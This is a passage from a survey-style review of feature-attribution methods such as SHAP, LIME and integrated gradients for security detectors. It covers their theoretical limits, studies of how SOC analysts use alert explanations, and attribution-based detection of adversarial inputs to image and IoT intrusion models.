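where L limits how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries find it 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially when several features change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries, which is still only a third of what each Kernel SHAP explanation took in the earlier 12-feature example.

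The guarantee needs a known L, which tree ensembles lack because their output jumps. A team that can read the trees can instead get an exact answer by testing one value of the feature between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. This works because, with the other features held fixed, the output changes only at the thresholds written into the trees.

Direct queries require somebody to know what to ask. For an analyst with a hundred features and no idea where to start, a SHAP list is a reasonable source of candidates to test. The risk is that nobody will test the features near the bottom of the list, some of which may matter.

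### Correlated features make rankings arbitrary

A SHAP ranking can also depend on the random seed used in training. Suppose the country of a login's IP address and the time zone of its browser agree in nearly all the training data. A tree-based model could use either. With one seed, it splits on the country early and then gains little from the time zone. With another, the reverse happens. The two models are about equally accurate, but SHAP ranks the country first for one and the time zone first for the other.

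In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no global ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same when the team retrains, and put every feature in order. If two equally good models use a pair of features in opposite orders, the ranking must change between models, misdescribe one of them, or declare a tie. For gradient-boosted trees, they derive that the favoured feature's score exceeds its partner's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

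This is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers, and some of its claims deserve more trust than others. Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, software that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms fit real models. One axiom makes a feature's score proportional to how often the model uses it, which is only roughly true. Caraker and colleagues also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both. The central argument seems safe because it needs only the existence of two equally good models that disagree. The factor of 5 and the 68% need confirmation from other researchers.

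They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, and report that this brings the flip rate below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. Averaging suits a team that wants to know which information in its data predicts attacks, but it is a poor way to explain an alert, because only one of those models is deployed. If that model relies on the country, an attacker can get past it with a proxy in the right country, and the averaged scores would hide this by showing the country and the time zone as tied.

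Correlation can also distort the ranking for a single fixed model. *RelShap* (2026) describes a test in which a person's age determines their life stage, and the model contains an extra term that responds only to impossible combinations of the two. The term was never active in training or testing. As its size increased, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first more often, even though the model's outputs for real people did not change. Two variants that try to avoid impossible combinations were less sensitive to the term but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of people.

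### When an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a more basic objection, starting from a different definition of importance. They look for a set of features whose current values guarantee the verdict, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

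*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) constructs classifiers whose exact Shapley values rank some irrelevant features above relevant ones and give some relevant features a score of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the definitions to numerical outputs by treating sufficiently close outputs as the same.

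A login detector can have this fault. Suppose a VPN hides the device used to log in, so the model gives all VPN logins the same risk. The alert threshold is 0.5.

| Route | Known device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Through the VPN | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Direct | 0.45 | 0.85 |

An employee logs in through the VPN from a known device, and the login triggers an alert with a risk score of 0.55. The VPN alone guarantees the alert, so it is relevant and the device is not. In the background data, the four combinations of VPN or no VPN and known or unknown device are equally common, and the average risk is 0.60. Adding the VPN first lowers the expected risk from 0.60 to 0.55, while adding it after the device raises the expected risk from 0.50 to 0.55. The VPN's SHAP score is the average of these two changes, −0.05 and +0.05, which is zero. The device's score is −0.05. An analyst shown only the nonzero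 scores would see the device, which makes no difference to this login's risk, and miss the VPN, without which there would have been no alert.

The score is calculated correctly. It includes the device's large effect on direct logins, which make up half of the background logins. The dummy axiom is therefore weaker than the common claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction scores zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) disputes that claim and adds that irrelevant features are no use for creating adversarial examples. Changing the device alone would not help someone get this login past the detector.

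One defence of SHAP is that it measures something other than membership in a minimal sufficient set. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), which predates the dispute, discusses a review containing both "nice" and "good", where "nice" sets the sentiment score but "good" would still have produced a fairly high score if "nice" were missing. A minimal sufficient set leaves "good" out, while Shapley values give it credit, and both choices are defensible. The device in the VPN example is like "good", since it would matter if the VPN were absent.

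The critics have also shifted the blame from Shapley's formula to the payoff v(S), which SHAP sets to an expected output (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *On Correcting SHAP Scores*). If the payoff were instead 1 when the features in S guarantee the alert and 0 otherwise, the VPN would score 1 and the device 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same group, compares the SHAP library's rankings with redefined scores and finds differences every time, most of them large. These differences are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem, because the comparison takes the group's own definition as the standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still presents SHAP as a prime example of a method that provably lacks rigour.

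*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no score that is zero for all irrelevant features and no others can be quick to compute in every case. The objection shows that a zero score does not justify ignoring a feature, but the constructed examples do not establish how often this misranking occurs with trained detectors.

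### Logic-based explanations of 5G alerts

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, tried the alternative on security data. They trained gradient-boosted tree models on three sets of 5G attack traffic and explained 268 correct alerts with both Tree SHAP and VoTE-XAI, a logic-based tool for tree ensembles. VoTE-XAI starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining values no longer guarantee the verdict. They timed both tools on 3,600 alerts.

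| | Floods and scans (92 features) | Signalling attacks (478 features) | Session-control attacks (83 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a positive SHAP score | 20–25 | 59–90 | 16–20 |
| Features in one VoTE-XAI explanation | 6–15 | 27–41 | 4–6 |
| Mean time, Tree SHAP | 32 ms | 34 ms | 30 ms |
| Mean time, one VoTE-XAI explanation | 2 ms | 1.7 ms | 1 ms |

Finding one minimal explanation is much easier than deciding whether a feature is relevant, which can require searching every minimal explanation. Computing them all took up to 9 seconds per alert on the data with 92 features, and about 17 hours per attack class on the data with 478.

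The length comparison favours VoTE-XAI because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani count every positive SHAP score, however small, while an analyst would normally see only the top ten. The same alert may also have hundreds of minimal explanations, and removing features in a different order can produce a different one. VoTE-XAI is also model-specific, so it does not work on a rented detector whose trees the team cannot read.

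Their finding that VoTE-XAI is more stable than SHAP rests on a different measurement for each tool. For SHAP, they measured how widely a feature's score ranged across alerts of one attack type. Mean packet size, for example, scored from 1.05 to 8.28 in one kind of flood attack. For VoTE-XAI, they counted how often a feature appeared in the minimal explanations. A feature can appear every time while its effect varies widely, and SHAP scores ought to vary if the alerts differ. So the result does not show that SHAP is less reliable.

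The disagreement over individual features is more informative. Total bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal explanations for one type of port scan, yet its average SHAP score was roughly zero. VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top-ranked features. As the VPN example would predict, a feature with a high SHAP score usually helped guarantee the alert, but a score near zero was a poor reason to rule a feature out.

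### Dependence, reasoning and cause

The claims "the output depended on this feature", "the model reasons this way" and "this feature caused the event" need different evidence. When "new device" is at the top of a list of scores, it is easy to move from the first claim to the second and then to the third without that evidence.

A nonzero SHAP score proves that the model depends on the feature if the method fills in absent features independently and computes the score exactly. The score averages the changes from adding the feature, so at least one of those changes must be nonzero. A nonzero score does not prove that the feature matters for this login, as the device in the VPN example shows. A zero score proves even less. *Null importance* (2026) points out that contributions can cancel, as the VPN's did, and that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of payoff.

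A list of attribution scores does not show how features combine, which a claim about a model's reasoning has to include. An analyst might write that the model flagged a login because a new device made a large download. That describes a model that needs both features, but a model that adds up separate evidence from each can produce the same list. Querying the model on all four combinations of the two features would distinguish these cases. The analyst would still know only how the outputs behave, since a decision tree and a neural network can return the same four numbers through different steps.

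Querying the model cannot establish what caused an event. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) uses the theory of causation to argue for independent filling over conditional filling, but the intervention it considers is a change to the model's input. Changing the recorded hour from midnight to noon may lower a login's risk score, but that does not show whether the hour played any part in the intrusion. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) concludes that attempts to repair these scores introduce a need for causal reasoning. Such reasoning requires knowledge of the network and the people on it that the detector does not contain.

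The 5G study may include an example of this gap. In the flood and scan data, the flow sequence number has the highest average SHAP scores across the attack types, and it appears in every minimal explanation for all but one attack type. The two methods agree, and the model very probably depends on that number. However, a flow's position in a recording does not make it an attack. If the number is just a counter and the testbed ran its attacks in blocks, the number would separate attacks from ordinary traffic very well in that data. Both explanations would then describe the model correctly but would not help anyone stop the attack.

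## Explaining alerts to security analysts

An analyst who receives an alert has to decide whether to close it or pass it on as a possible attack. Knowing what the model relied on may help, but it may also be irrelevant to that decision, as with the flow sequence number.

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual path of an alert. Detectors on computers and networks send low-level alerts to a central system, which links related ones, ranks them and raises an alarm. Triage comes next, then confirmation and repair. The feature list normally appears at triage, where the analyst checks it against other records, such as login histories or threat reports, and then closes or escalates the alert.

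A list of feature attributions might save analysts time, stop them from dismissing real attacks, or help them judge when to believe the model. These aims can conflict. Suppose a team handles 1,000 alerts a week and 10 are real attacks. Saving one minute per alert frees nearly 17 hours, but that is not worth it if the team also dismisses one more attack. Overall accuracy would barely show the extra missed attack, since an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time.

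Analysts' trust should be measured separately for correct alerts and false alarms. Suppose analysts accept 80% of the model's correct alerts and 60% of its false alarms. If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 70%, the analysts have only become more willing to accept alerts in general. If the figures move to 85% and 40%, the explanations are helping them tell correct alerts from false alarms.

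### Six explanation methods on four detectors

Most research on explaining alerts has tested the attribution scores without involving analysts. In 2020, Warnecke and colleagues published the founding comparison of explanation methods for security. They write that security researchers had until then examined only one method, LEMNA, which fits a mixture of linear models where LIME fits one. They compared LEMNA with LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the model's output backwards through the network to the features, keeping the total the same at every layer.

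The detectors were all neural networks. Besides the PDF detector and the two Android detectors in the earlier timing table, the researchers used VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of C and C++ code. They judged each method on its faithfulness, coverage, stability, speed and resistance to manipulation, and on how few features it singled out.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a neural network's output, so their test of faithfulness is indirect. It sets the k highest-scoring features to zero and records the score that the model still gives its original verdict, c:

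$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x,f)=f(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$$

Suppose a detector gives a PDF a score of 0.98 for being malicious. If removing the top ten features on the list lowers the score to 0.30, the list included features that mattered. If the score only falls to 0.95, the features that mattered weren't on the list. The table shows the area under the curve of the score against k, the number of top features removed, so lower numbers are better.

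| Method | PDF malware | Android app properties | Android bytecode | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.565 | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| LEMNA | 0.405 | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
| Plain gradients | 0.213 | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.206 | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.213 | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.625 |

Kernel SHAP came last on three of the four detectors. On bytecode, only integrated gradients and LRP found features whose removal made much difference. LIME matched integrated gradients only on source code.

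One piece of that code shows why an analyst can't pick the better explanation by eye. The program uses memmove to copy 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlights memmove, while integrated gradients highlights an earlier call to wmemset, which LIME counts as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's answer, because the memmove line contains the bug. But that doesn't show that the network relied on that line, and the removal test gives the two methods almost the same score on this detector.

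Warnecke and colleagues also ran each method three times on the same inputs and counted how many top features recurred. On three of the detectors, about four of LIME's top ten features recurred, and three to five of Kernel SHAP's. On bytecode, where the comparison covered the top 50, about seven of Kernel SHAP's features recurred and fewer than one of LIME's. The two gradient methods and LRP always returned the same list because they involve no random sampling. If an analyst reopens an alert and most of the reasons have changed, the analyst has good grounds for ignoring them.

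Integrated gradients and LRP did best because they use the network's weights directly. LIME had to estimate scores for all the bytecode features from its 500 perturbed copies, so it was almost certain to do poorly. The methods that use the weights also marked fewer features as important. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave only 14 features a score above a fifth of the maximum, while LEMNA scored 2,048 features that high, too many to check by hand.

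These results do not apply to every use of SHAP. Tree SHAP does not sample, so it would pass the repeat test on a tree-based detector. But the repeat test is a weak check on any method without randomness, because such a method can return the same wrong list every time, or a completely different list when a packet is one byte longer. The removal test sets features to zero, as LIME and Kernel SHAP did when making their perturbed copies. Using realistic files as the background instead might change the ranking of methods.

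Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for users with access to the network's internals, and LIME for those without it. For commercial products, they would prefer that vendors supply explanations computed from the model's internals than that customers approximate them from its inputs and outputs.

### Shortcuts that the explanations exposed

The strongest case for attributions in this study is what the researchers learned from them about the PDF detector, which classified 99.4% of its test files correctly. Counts of JavaScript elements dominated its explanations, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript. But the detector also relied on the number of trailer sections in a file and the number of boxes in US letter size. Paper size may hint at where someone made a document, but it has nothing to do with an attack.

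Warnecke and colleagues then checked the data and found JavaScript in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. An attacker who avoided or disguised JavaScript might get past the detector.

The Android detector that reads app properties used a different shortcut: it treated a touchscreen requirement, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have them too. It flagged malware on better evidence, including permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to charge victims through premium numbers. In VulDeePecker, many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The system also cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens, which in the memmove example removed most of the line that creates the destination buffer.

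Explanations can also support a detector by showing that it has learned something about what the malware does. In every sample of GoldDream, a family of Android malware, the explanations of the bytecode detector highlighted the same sequence of instructions. These instructions belong to the routine that intercepts text messages and calls and saves them to a file before the malware sends them to a server.

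Accuracy on the test set could not have revealed the shortcuts, because the test files came from the same collections as the training files. These findings are good evidence for attributions in general but weaker evidence for SHAP and LIME, because the PDF analysis used integrated gradients and the bytecode analysis used LRP and integrated gradients. On a harmless Android app where plain gradients revealed the touchscreen shortcut, SHAP returned the list of zeros mentioned earlier.

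The developer also gains more than the analyst from finding paper size near the top of the attributions, because the developer can clean the data and retrain. The analyst learns that the alert has a weak basis, but still has to find out whether the PDF is malicious.

### Different methods, different reasons

Bhusal and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network that monitors logs. It predicts the next event from the previous ten and treats a surprising event as an anomaly. Trained on logs from a distributed file system, it reached an F1 score (which combines missed anomalies and false alarms) of 94%. The researchers then ran seven attribution methods on one anomalous sequence.

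The sequence began with event 4, a message that the system was receiving a block of data. Plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT all ranked event 4 as the strongest reason for the alert. The other methods gave it a negative score, counting it as evidence against an anomaly. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion ranked event 10, a message that a process was terminating, highest. Analysts given the same alert would therefore start with the arriving block or set it aside depending on which software they used.

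SHAP and LIME will inevitably disagree to some extent because they measure different quantities. Analysts can tolerate this if the two lists of important features mostly overlap. But if a feature has opposite signs for the same event, it counts as evidence for the alert under one method and against it under the other.

Bhusal and colleagues also tried DeepAID, a method designed for security that looks for the most similar normal sequence and shows the difference. It found an exception message where the normal sequence had "Verification succeeded". This difference is easier to act on than a column of scores, because the analyst can look up the exception and ask why verification did not happen.

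The rankings diverged for PDF malware too. Bhusal and colleagues trained a small network on the same 135 features as the earlier study and reported each method's top ten. LIME and SHAP shared three of their ten features, and occlusion shared none with either. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced the same ten in the same order, but this is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct than it seems, because the two methods are closely related and can make the same mistakes.

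The lists also conflict with the earlier study, in which Warnecke and colleagues used integrated gradients and found JavaScript counts among the main signs of malware. In the new test, neither integrated gradients nor SHAP has a JavaScript count in its top ten, though LIME has three. The earlier study converted the features to yes-or-no values, so a large count had no more effect than a small one. This difference in coding may explain the conflict, but the networks may also have learned different things.

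Bhusal and colleagues then showed the explanations to security experts and rated them for coherence (how well they fit the expert's knowledge) and actionability (how much they guide a decision). Explanations of log anomalies rated low on both. Explanations of PDF malware rated medium for coherence and low to medium for actionability. These ratings come from one log expert and one malware expert, each with over ten years' experience. The researchers interviewed four people in total, two of them about altered images. The results are informed opinions, but there are too few to estimate what analysts in general think.

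The log expert needed help with the colours in the table, then said that event 4 should not have been a top choice. The malware expert would keep only the methods that ranked the average position of images in the file highest, followed by the maximum and minimum positions.

That is a risky way to choose an explanation method, because it favors lists that match the expert's expectations, whatever the model does. Paper size came to light in the earlier study because it appeared in an explanation where no expert would have put it. An expert who rejects surprising lists may miss such faults. But a surprising list may also be wrong. *Poster* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a later summary of the same work, leaves open whether the irrelevant features come from the model or from the explanation method. It recommends readable models, such as Lasso regression (a linear model that ignores most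 features), when the data has few dimensions.

In the study's numerical tests, integrated gradients had the highest faithfulness, at 0.78, against 0.22 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP. Occlusion scored 0.68, but Bhusal and colleagues judged its explanations poor when they read them, so a high score did not guarantee a good explanation.

### Real alerts from a university

Kalakoti and colleagues ran a test closer to daily work, using alerts from Suricata, the rule-based intrusion detection system at Tallinn University of Technology. Staff in the university's security operations centre had labelled groups of alerts from 60 days in early 2022 as important or irrelevant. A neural network trained on these labels misclassified only 15 of 4,000 test alerts, but half of the 4,000 were important, a far higher share than a real queue would contain.

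The centre's analysts named five features they consider essential, including how often a rule fires per day and how closely an alert group resembles others. The researchers then measured how many of these each method ranked near the top. They also measured faithfulness as the correlation between features' scores and the change in the model's output when baseline values replace those features.

| Method | Faithfulness | Share of the analysts' features found |
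|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the explanations align substantially with the analysts' features. That is a fair conclusion for DeepLIFT, but on average Deep SHAP found fewer than half of those features and integrated gradients found about a third.

More overlap isn't always better, because an accurate explanation of a model that has learned a shortcut would overlap little with the analysts' list. No analyst used the explanations to classify an alert, so the study does not show whether they would have helped.

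Integrated gradients was the most faithful method in both earlier studies but the least faithful here. *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security* (Lukás and García, 2024) argues that the best method depends on the task, the data, the model and the model's purpose, and these results fit that view. The gap between DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP is more surprising, because Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Different baselines or software may explain it. A team therefore needs to repeat the removal test on its own detector, with the software and baseline its analysts will use.

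In a worked example from the paper, LIME explained an important alert partly by the condition "SCAS ≤ 1.00". SCAS is a label from a clustering program and is always 0 or 1, so every alert in the data meets the condition, and the analyst learns nothing about this alert from it. The score LIME gave the condition may still be a correct output of its binning.

### What analysts say about explanations

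Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including front-line analysts, team leads, developers and managers, and asked whether each of four kinds of explanation would help. Fifteen expected highlighted features, the form that SHAP and LIME provide, to be helpful. Sixteen said the same of similar past examples, 16 of the history of the file or address, and 14 of a confidence score. Only three of the 18 had seen highlighted features in a security tool, so most of these answers are predictions.

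Ten participants wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the event. Highlighted features are better suited to checking the model. One manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block to stop an intruder moving to other machines, but a feature score can't provide that. Others wanted to know who was attacking and whether the attack was part of a pattern.

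Some participants also worried that explanations would create more work. One manager had yet to find a tool whose alerts didn't need investigating anyway. Another participant described the most serious risk, that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that an alert is a false positive and let the attack go ahead. An explanation can therefore increase wrong dismissals even if analysts like it and work faster with it.

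In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) showed SHAP and LIME to ten people at one operations centre. The participants compared an alert from a hand-written Suricata rule with an alert from a neural network. The rule fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. Its alert came with a reason that anyone in the centre could read. The neural network's came with the three features that SHAP or LIME scored highest and a description of each.

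Participants said the scores drew their attention to features they would not have considered. One said this would speed up the work because an analyst could start with the most important values. But as a group they saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, and thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. Many also wanted to understand the model as a whole, which Eriksson and Grov had assumed only developers would need.

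There is some reason to doubt the new insight. The second feature on the SHAP list was a time-to-live value of 254, a counter in each packet that limits how far it travels. The training data came from a public test set, and the value may reflect how the attacking machines in that test were set up. If so, analysts mistook a fact about the test set for a fact about network scans, but ten interviews about one alert aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

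The larger *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) surveyed 248 people in security operations and interviewed 24 analysts on four continents about the limits of SHAP, LIME and LEMNA. It models how the complexity and timing of an explanation affect its perceived usefulness and analysts' trust. A sample that size can represent analysts' opinions much better than ten people from one centre, but analysts may find an explanation useful and still make the same mistakes.

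Work from 2026 focuses more on how explanations fit into analysts' work. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists poor connections to existing tools, formats that don't match security concepts, and delays during live investigations as the most persistent barriers. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked inside an operations centre and found that analysts spent much of triage gathering the same kinds of evidence from several systems. The researchers built an AI assistant that collects this evidence and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. A SHAP list might tell the analyst which system to open first, but the analyst would still have to gather the evidence.

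### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most of the evidence so far is about people's opinions of the explanations or about the scores themselves. *PROVEX* (2025), which explains alerts from a detector that tracks chains of activity on a computer, is typical. In its case study, it picks out a web server starting a command shell, which was new to the detector and is an excellent lead for an analyst. But the claim that its explanations are helpful rests on feedback from peers and the developers' own analysis of an attack whose details they already knew.

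Two recent studies measured decisions. One of them, *ContextBuddy* (2025), compared how accurately and quickly people classified intrusion alerts alone, with one-time AI support, and with AI support they could use repeatedly. The support included SHAP-based scores and advice on interpreting them. Because the scores were only part of the support, any difference between the groups would not show how much the scores contributed.

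*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four explanation strategies. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each strategy, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. The researchers recorded accuracy, time, mental workload and trust. These are the right kind of measurements, but the study has only 96 decisions per strategy. If people are right about three quarters of the time, chance could easily produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between two strategies, though having the same people use all four reduces this somewhat. The study is therefore probably too small to detect a modest improvement, though it could detect a large one.

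*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes such studies as scarce, particularly for situations where one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. Alert triage is one of them, because dismissing an attack may be much more harmful than wasting time on an unnecessary investigation.

A security team could run the missing experiment by hiding the SHAP list on a random half of its alerts. It would soon have thousands of alerts for comparing how long analysts take with and without the list. Wrong dismissals are much harder to study. If analysts now dismiss 10% of real attacks and the list halves that rate, the team would need, by a standard calculation, about 435 real attacks in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CrowdStrike's researchers had only 28 known cases. A team would therefore have to plant simulated attacks among the ordinary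 alerts. It would also need to include some that the detector gets wrong, to find out whether the explanations lead analysts to catch the detector's mistakes or to repeat them.

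## Using attribution patterns to detect hostile inputs

Explaining alerts doesn't help against an attacker who avoids triggering them. Feature attributions may still expose the attacker's adversarial example, because a model can assign an input to one class even when the input's attribution scores look unlike those typical of that class.

Suppose a login model has an average risk of 0.30 over its background logins and gives two new logins the same risk, 0.10.

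| | Device | Download size | Browser string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary login | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Altered login | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.20 |

The model passes both the ordinary login and the altered one. The ordinary login's risk is low because of a familiar device and a small download. In the altered login, a new device and a large download raise the risk, but a strange browser string lowers it by more. A program could tell the logins apart using the attribution scores, but not using the two risks alone.

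Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a reason to expect this. They assume that a model uses both robust features, such as a car's wheels, and fragile patterns that predict the class well but that people don't notice. An attacker limited to small changes will mostly alter the fragile patterns, so the model's decision should depend on them more than usual. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, conjecture instead that attacks tend to push inputs into regions where the model's output is unstable.

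Detection can still make mistakes under either account. A new employee on an unusual device may get a strange pattern of attribution scores without doing anything wrong, and an attacker may find a change to the input that leaves the pattern looking normal.

### From scores to a detector

The defender first lists each input's scores in a fixed order as a vector. The simplest detector reduces the vector to one number, such as how widely the scores spread, and flags inputs on the wrong side of a threshold. Another option is to train a second classifier on vectors from clean and adversarial inputs. Defenders without examples of attacks can train a model on clean vectors only and flag whatever fits it badly. (A backdoor trigger might disturb the scores in a similar way, but then the model itself is also at fault.)

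*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) trained separate classifiers on the SHAP values of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an altered copy of each. Two off-the-shelf classifiers separated the originals from the copies with high accuracy. However, all the copies came from versions of one attack, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise marks particular to that attack.

### SHAP signatures

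Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai used a wider range of attacks and computed SHAP values for the neurons in the penultimate layer, the last layer before the output, rather than for the pixels. They chose this layer because its neurons represent higher-level properties of the image. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 64 neurons in that layer. Deep SHAP gives each neuron one score per class, so every image gets 640 scores, which they call its signature. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 128 neurons in that layer, so each image gets 1,280 scores.

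In one example, Fidel and colleagues altered a photograph of a car so that the network classified it as a cat. The signatures of normal cars had five distinctive rows. The altered car's signature kept two of them and gained part of a pattern that normal cats share. The researchers speculate that the two remaining rows represent robust features of cars.

They then trained a small neural network to tell normal signatures from adversarial ones. Its AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

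To test whether a detector trained on known attacks also catches new ones, Fidel and colleagues left out one attack at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing attack. The AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, practically the same as before. But they counted versions of the same algorithm as different attacks if they measured the size of the change to the image differently, so the training data could include a close variant of the attack being tested.

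Yang and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, training their detector on one attack and testing it on five others. Its AUC was 0.992 on one of these but 0.796 on another, compared with 0.997 when it was trained on that same attack. Transfer therefore seems to depend a good deal on how varied the training attacks are.

### Thresholds on the spread of the scores

Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses the interquartile range of an image's attribution scores, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They computed the scores by occlusion, blanking one pixel at a time, and found that altered images usually had a wider spread than natural ones. This measure alone worked badly when the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers varied, so they added the spread of scores for neurons in the hidden layers and trained a simple classifier on all the spreads.

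Bhusal and colleagues tested the plain threshold in the survey that also covered logs and PDF malware. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that makes many small changes while keeping the total change within a limit. They measured spread by the coefficient of the interquartile range, a relative measure, and by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. Precision is the share of flagged images that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flagged.

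| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interquartile coefficient | 99.38% | 93.64% |
| MNIST, median absolute deviation | 82.89% | 82.36% |
| CIFAR-10, interquartile coefficient | 90.12% | 82.85% |
| CIFAR-10, median absolute deviation | 99.63% | 93.50% |

Which measure worked better depended on the data set, and so did the direction of the test. Bhusal and colleagues flagged MNIST images whose median absolute deviation was above 0.011, but CIFAR-10 images whose deviation was below 0.75. Yang and colleagues, however, had found larger deviations in their altered CIFAR-10 images. So a wide spread isn't a general sign of tampering, and a team would need adversarial examples from its own model just to know which side of the threshold to flag.

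The choice of attribution method also mattered. With plain gradients, the spread of attribution scores differed visibly between clean and altered images, but with integrated gradients the difference was not statistically significant. Integrated gradients had the highest faithfulness in the same survey, which makes it hard for a team to use one set of scores for everything. Accurate scores for an altered image needn't look unusual, and a noisier method's scores may change more when an image is altered.

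In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) later tested the interquartile range with integrated gradients on more attacks. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but 0.51 on a CIFAR-10 network, about as good as random guessing. This fits the earlier finding, but it isn't a fair test of everything in *ML-LOO*, because it left out the hidden layers and used integrated gradients instead of occlusion, which gave Yang and colleagues their best results.

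The PASA detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's outputs and integrated gradients change. They changed more for adversarial images than for clean ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the method unsupervised, and its thresholds come from clean images alone, but it uses adversarial images to choose the amount of noise that detects them best.

### SHAP fingerprints for network traffic

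All these results come from images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on intrusion detection for the Internet of Things (networked sensors, appliances and similar devices) in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*. They trained a neural network on part of CIC-IoT2023, a public collection of traffic from 105 devices and 33 kinds of attack, to label each record benign or malicious from 39 features.

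Deep SHAP then gave each record 39 scores, which together form its fingerprint. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it on fingerprints of unaltered records, so it should rebuild those well and fingerprints of altered records badly. They set the detection threshold at the 99th percentile of the rebuilding error on unaltered validation data.

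They tested the detector on 10,000 unaltered records and, for each of three attacks, 10,000 altered records. The attacks were PGD; the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step; and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the verdict. As a baseline, they trained a network with the same architecture on FGSM examples.

| | SHAP fingerprints | Adversarially trained baseline |
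|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM records missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD records missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool records missed | 96 | 3,351 |

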